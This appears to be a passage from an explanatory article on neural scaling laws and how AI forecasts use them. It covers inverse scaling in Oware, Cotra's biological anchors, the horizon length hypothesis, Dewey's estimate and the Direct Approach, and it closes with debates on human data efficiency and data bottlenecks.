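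In Checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds, larger networks played better up to a point and then got worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Both games also have unusual position frequencies. Players remove pieces as they go, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become common. When Oware positions are ranked by frequency, late-game positions make up almost none of the top ranks but over 80% of those beyond about the hundredth.

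Larger Oware networks predicted these late positions better and the opening positions worse. This hurt their play because openings matter more, and AlphaZero's search can handle most endings even without a good network. The largest network first improved on openings and then got worse at them later in training. The quantization model doesn't predict this, since its larger networks learn additional sub-problems without losing earlier ones.

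Neumann and Gros suggest that the targets for opening positions kept changing as the program improved, while the results of late positions were already settled. That would make openings easier to forget. But removing all late positions from training didn't solve the problem, so unusual frequencies may be only part of the cause. Language models usually train on fixed text, so this kind of forgetting may not apply to them.

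### Common mechanisms that appear late

In a January 2026 essay reassessing the theory, Michaud conceded that some mechanisms may be useful very often but appear only at large scale because they are hard to learn. The original model can't represent this, because in it the order of learning depends only on frequency.

Induction heads are a mild example because they could help from the first batch of text, but models learn simpler word patterns first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also points to evidence that models learn short word sequences before longer ones. Minniti and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model may therefore have to learn a skill's parts before the skill itself, even if the skill is common.

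Forecasts based on frequency would miss such mechanisms. In the earlier example, a skill that helps with one token in a billion appears at around a trillion tokens. A skill that helps with one token in 1,000 but takes a billion examples to learn appears at the same point. If each skill lowers the loss by 1 nat wherever it applies, the rare one lowers the average loss by a billionth of a nat and the common one by a thousandth.

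A drop of a thousandth of a nat would be hard to see in a loss curve. If a mechanism lowered the loss by one nat on one token in 20, the average loss would fall by 0.05 nats, which should produce a visible bend. The smooth curves measured so far therefore suggest that models rarely acquire very common mechanisms late and all at once. They don't rule out models acquiring less common mechanisms this way, or a large change beyond the range researchers have tested.

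## How AI forecasts have used the power law

Forecasters have used scaling laws to estimate how much data and compute it would take to train an AI system that could do most human work. They extend a fitted curve far beyond the largest existing models. Their estimates depend on which curve they extend and how they decide where to stop.

### Cotra's 2020 model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the estimate relies on one formula:

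training compute = F · H · K·P^s

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, K is a constant, and K·P^s is the number of data points, each lasting one horizon.

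Cotra set F, the computation a model uses per subjective second, at about 10^16 FLOPs, ten times the central estimate for the human brain. A typical 2020 network using that much computation would have had about one parameter for every 30 of those FLOPs. This puts P, the number of parameters, at about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The power law for data, 1,700·P^0.8, then gives about 650 trillion data points. If each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes about 6.5×10^30 FLOPs.

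According to a summary by Epoch AI, the data term is based on learning theory and empirical evidence. Its exponent of 0.8 lies between the 1 suggested by parameter counting and the 0.74 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended to avoid overfitting. The simple theory of rare sub-problems doesn't support an exponent of 0.8, because it requires s to be above 1.

Cotra combined this formula with cruder comparisons to biology, such as the total computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Epoch AI lists the weights and median estimates:

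| Hypothesis | Weight | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 15% | 10^32 |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3×10^34 |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10% | 10^33 |
| Computation over evolutionary history | 10% | 10^41 |
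| Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. The data power law affects the first four rows, which have 75% of the weight.

### How much depends on the exponent

Raising s from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data needed for 3×10^14 parameters by P^0.2, or about 790, if K stays at 1,700. But keeping K fixed means that both values of s give the same data requirement for a model with one parameter, which nobody has measured. If they instead give the same requirement at 100 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest language models of 2020, raising s multiplies the data by only 3,000^0.2, or about 5.

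| s | Data relative to s = 0.8, with K fixed | Data relative to s = 0.8, if the curves agree at 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/17,000,000 | 1/55 |
| 0.74 | 1/7 | 1/1.6 |
| 1 | 790 | 5 |
| 1.17 | 230,000 | 19 |
| 1.6 | 380 billion | 600 |

The last column better shows how uncertainty about the slope affects the forecast, because the measurements fix the curve near the models that researchers have trained. The height of the curve is also uncertain. At 100 billion parameters, Cotra's formula gives about 1.1 trillion data points, while Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2 trillion tokens. Using 20 data points per parameter for the brain-sized model would increase the data about ninefold.

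Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every 2 years after 2025, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every 2 to 3 years. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a fivefold increase in the data needed would delay the forecast by about 2 years, and a 790-fold increase by about 7, assuming no trend reaches the limit Cotra set for it.

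### Horizon length

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, H, which is how long it takes to get feedback on an action. A model that predicts the next token gets feedback at once, while a company may take years to find out whether a decision was good. The compute estimate is proportional to H, so a one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much compute as a one-second horizon.

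Cotra's main argument for a long horizon rested on the premise that a single transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Gradient descent is far less efficient. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Developers might therefore use gradient descent to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Human learning ability probably evolved over many generations, each lasting months or years, so comparing two slightly different learners might also take months or years.

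Cotra estimated the cost of training a hypothetical model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. The model has 3 billion parameters, uses 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second and has a horizon of one hour. Under the formula, it would need 65 billion data points, or about 7 million years of play. Training would take about 2×10^25 FLOPs and cost roughly $200 million at the prices Cotra assumed.

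Developers can also shorten the horizon. They can reward actions that they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. They can train a model to imitate experts, or to learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long chains. Some skills may also carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

Long-horizon skills may also be simple. Cotra describes a learner that has to control a complicated body and also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Moving is hard to learn but gives quick feedback, while choosing a direction is easy but gives slow feedback. If N data points go to moving and M to choosing a direction, the average horizon is

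(N·1 + M·10,000) / (N + M)

With N = 1,000,000 and M = 100, this is only about 2 steps. Cotra wasn't sure how well the example represents real training, because it is hard to tell how much of a model's capacity goes to each skill. Still, a Dota 2 bot played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, even though a game lasts about 20 minutes.

### The horizon length hypothesis

Villalobos reviewed the evidence for this part of the model in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that training compute grows in proportion to the horizon length and as a power of model size, with the same exponent for every task. Feedback takes less than a second when balancing a pole and months or years when running a company, so the horizons of these tasks could differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

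The theoretical evidence weakly favors the hypothesis. Several results suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters, and longer horizons make gradient estimates noisier, as in Hilton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. But the measured exponents vary widely between tasks. Villalobos attributes some of this variation to poor measurement, since Henighan and colleagues' training runs were probably not optimal. He still gives a probability of more than 50% that the true exponent is 1.

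A commenter on the review read its exponents as ranging from about 0.3 to 1.6, and calculated that Cotra's model could need anywhere from 10^7 to 10^24 data points. That calculation uses the same K for every exponent. If K is instead adjusted so that the curves agree at 100 billion parameters, the range is still large, but it is about 33,000-fold rather than 10^17-fold.

Villalobos's main objection is that a task's horizon doesn't determine how people train a model to do it. Developers can train a model on short tasks first and transfer what it has learned, or use a curriculum of increasingly hard examples. The final task may then need little long-horizon data, so applying the formula to the whole task overestimates the compute needed. Language models are already trained this way, mostly on next-token prediction and to a lesser extent with feedback on longer outputs.

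Villalobos suggests estimating the compute for each phase separately, but nobody knows how to divide a task such as running a company into parts with known horizons. The hypothesis may therefore be useful for qualitative reasoning but not for forecasting amounts of compute.

Slow feedback has become a bigger problem as developers have turned to reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this shift reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has many of the necessary skills, so the total data needed doesn't necessarily rise by the same factor.

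### Dewey's estimate

Dewey, in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), extended the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for loss as a joint function of model size and data. Taking compute as roughly N·D and minimizing the loss for a fixed budget gives

D = D_c·(a_D/a_N)·(N/N_c)^(a_N/a_D)

As a check, Dewey put GPT-3's training compute into the formula with Kaplan and colleagues' constants. The formula gave a best model size of 127 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's actual 175 billion, though OpenAI had used the same research to choose that size.

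To set the target, Dewey assumed that one second of brain activity takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs, which corresponds to a model with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. Dewey then pessimistically assumed that the brain performs every task as well as a model of that size could after unlimited training. A model trained on a compute-optimal amount of data would need about twice as many parameters to reach the same loss.

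The resulting estimate is 10^12 to 10^26 data points. The range of model sizes can account for at most 4 of these 14 orders of magnitude, because Dewey assumed s was between 0.5 and 1. The rest comes from uncertainty about the constants, especially D_c, which is larger for tasks with rare or poor feedback. D_c has much the same role as horizon length in Cotra's model.

Dewey meant these as upper bounds, since most tasks probably use only a small part of the brain. At the upper end, people could directly label or supervise only a tiny fraction of the training data. In 2022, Dewey added that the estimate didn't take Chinchilla into account.

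### The Direct Approach

Cotra and Dewey both based their choice of model size on the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method known as the Direct Approach, which uses a target loss instead. They argue that if a model can write a long scientific paper that an expert can't tell from a human one, it must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

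The target loss comes from the difference between the model's text and human text. The reducible loss L − E is the average evidence per token, in nats, that an ideal judge gets about which of the two wrote a passage. Reaching 90% confidence means reaching odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. The judge will be wrong a tenth of the time, so the average evidence needed is 0.9·2.2 − 0.1·2.2, or about 1.8 nats. If a human judge learns more slowly than the ideal one by some slowdown factor, then

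tokens needed ≈ 1.8 · slowdown / (L − E)

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats under the original formula, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens. A judge who learns 50 times more slowly would need about 350.

Now suppose that a transformative model has to fool this slower judge for 20,000 tokens. These values are near the middle of the ranges Barnett and Besiroglu used. The target for L − E is then 0.0044 nats. The two published versions of Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give very different requirements:

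| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4×10^15 | 5×10^18 | 10^35 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 2×10^15 | 2×10^16 | 3×10^32 |

The refit lowers the data requirement about 200-fold and the compute requirement about 400-fold. The target is only about a seventh of the standard error of the refit's estimate of the floor E, so the extrapolation relies on a part of the loss far too small to measure in the original runs.

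The method aims for an upper bound because a model can be very capable without resembling a person. For example, a program can play Go extremely well in a recognizably inhuman style. But the bound is valid only if the loss formula holds far beyond the measured range and if imitating the chosen text requires the skills in question.

Barnett and Besiroglu note that researchers could test parts of the method. They could measure the slowdown factor by having volunteers read text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a model wrote it. They could also compare the method's predictions for chess and Go with the compute that programs needed to master those games.

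The three forecasts therefore extend different curves:

| Forecast | Curve | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Data against model size | A network somewhat larger than the brain in compute |
| Dewey | Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for loss | The loss of a brain-sized model after unlimited training |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula for loss | Text that an expert can't tell from human text over a chosen length |

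### The forecasts and later events

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 result raised the best estimate of s from below 1 to about 1. In a discussion of the post by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need 10 times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. Hilton thought this would move the forecast date back by a few years.

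Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that the result should bring transformative AI closer, since developers could now reach a given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but pointed out that Cotra's model fixes the number of parameters in advance. In that model, finding that small models perform better with more data only increases the compute needed to train the fixed-size model. The effect on the forecast was smaller than it first appeared, because Cotra had already given substantial weight to exponents of 1 or more.

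By 2026, Cotra's median date of around 2050 looked too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the gain at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

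Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. Changing s from 0.8 to 1 changes the result by a factor of only about 5 when the curves agree at 100 billion parameters. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the yearly gap on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't optimize directly for a task that no model could yet do. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra should have assumed faster progress instead, because progress turned out to be faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecasting model.

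When John Crox put the newer estimates into a related model by Tom Davidson, the forecast moved to 2030. The change shows how sensitive such models are to the rate of progress, but it doesn't test Cotra's data formula. No developer is known to have trained a model with close to 3×10^14 parameters.

Astral Codex Ten also concludes that the disagreement about horizons mattered little, because the high and low estimates roughly cancel out. It compares Cotra's horizons with the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. These are different quantities, because a model may learn to do a day's work from feedback that arrives after every token or every few minutes.

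Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han tested this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with different combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and the newest model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

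The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, well below the threefold rate in the retrospective. Patel and Han list several possible reasons, including that some improvements help only at larger scales. Their tests used small models and relatively easy questions, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. But if much of the historical progress came from filtering web text, forecasters can't assume it will continue at the same rate, because the amount of text to filter is limited.

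### Can larger models make up for less data?

People learn from far less text than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is about 50,000 to a million or more times as many.

A larger model can reach the same loss with fewer examples, so brain-sized models might close this gap. Patel argues that they can't, because the additive formula limits how much data extra parameters can save. At the compute-optimal point, the part of the loss due to limited size is a_D/a_N times the part due to limited data. An infinitely large model removes the first part, so the second can grow until the total loss is the same as before. This reduces the data needed by a factor of

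(1 + a_D/a_N)^(1/a_D)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the factor is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of 10. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 7. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula, with the optimum Dewey derived, gives only 2.4. Patel's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the exact constants or on the additive formula alone.

Patel's estimate of a tenfold reduction in data depends on starting at the compute-optimal point, but Patel and Han say that developers may train leading models on up to 100 times the optimal amount of data. Starting from 100 times the optimal amount, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed 140-fold under the original constants and about 180-fold under the refit. Both reductions are much larger than Patel's, but still far smaller than the gap between the amounts of data that models and people need.

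The formulas also describe networks trained by current methods over a limited range of sizes. In the sparse parity experiments, wider networks found hidden patterns with less data, an effect that the additive formula leaves out. Much larger models trained on little data could therefore do better than the limit predicted by the fitted formula.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, published shortly before Patel's essay, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after more than a decade of learning about objects, movement and other people, so the driving lessons are more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

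The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised objects in a video game so that players couldn't recognize ladders, enemies or keys. When they hid the main visual cues together, players took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. Much of people's speed on the original game therefore came from knowledge they already had.

Children also learn from much more than words. The post estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large text collection contains. Patel replies that blind and deaf people receive far less sensory data but have the same general intelligence, and Steven Byrnes makes the same point in the LessWrong discussion. This argument weakens the idea that the volume of visual data explains human learning.

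Evolution could have supplied some of the missing training. Patel objects that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, too little to store the parameters of a trained model. But the genome could specify useful learning rules, goals and brain structures without storing what a person later learns.

Patel's stronger argument is that an educated person can learn another programming language without hundreds of teachers, while developers still pay many experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have. The LessWrong post counters that models can often use an unfamiliar notation or programming interface after seeing one example or reading the instructions. The size of the gap between people and models therefore depends on whether one measures learning during training or within a single session.

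Next-token loss is also a poor measure for this comparison, because people and language models are good at different things. The post notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022. A person with 200 million tokens of experience hasn't matched a language model's loss, so the data ratio doesn't show how efficiently people would reach it.

Model size may explain more of the gap for particular applications. The computer in a Tesla can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's estimated 150 trillion synapses. The difference is smaller for the largest language models. The post uses a rumored size of 10 trillion parameters, about one-fifteenth of the brain's synapse count. Under the additive formula, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger reduces the data needed by only a factor of about four.

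The post describes several methods that get more from each example, most of which use extra compute:

- EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. After about 2 hours of play per game, its average score on a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, though people still did better on 11 of the 26.
- In one experiment, training a language model first on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns helped more than training it first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.
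- Another method generates new documents related to those in the training set. It achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique data would have brought.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager learning to drive with an untrained network, but says a large gap remains because no existing general-purpose algorithm can explore virtual worlds, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years, then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The post's author thinks a much larger version of existing methods might come close to human driving with about two years of real experience.

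### Would better algorithms remove the bottleneck?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems could automate AI research and rapidly improve their own software. Even if current methods always need far more data than people do, these systems might design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

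Forethought argues that such an algorithm would probably work outside the tasks used to develop it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as humans would also need only a modest amount of real-world data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for 4 months, they would produce over 300 years of experience for each job.

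Forethought expects data shortages to slow the phase of rapid AI improvement in two ways. Developers currently use human experts to improve their data, but systems that surpass those experts would have to create better examples themselves. Models learning new research methods would also lack the millions of explanations and programs that taught earlier models about existing methods. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the phase. Data shortages could cause a longer delay before the phase begins, since automating AI research may require many specialized examples.

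In the fitted formula, with the refitted a_D of 0.37, a learning algorithm would have to lower the data term's coefficient B by a factor of about 70 to reach the same loss with 1/100,000 of the data. Each later halving of the loss would still take about 7 times as much data. An algorithm that instead raised a_D would also reduce the data needed for every later improvement.

Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper, whereas Vyas and colleagues found that feature learning did make it steeper. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data. Its case relies on human learning as proof that much better algorithms are possible, and on AI research becoming fast enough to find them.
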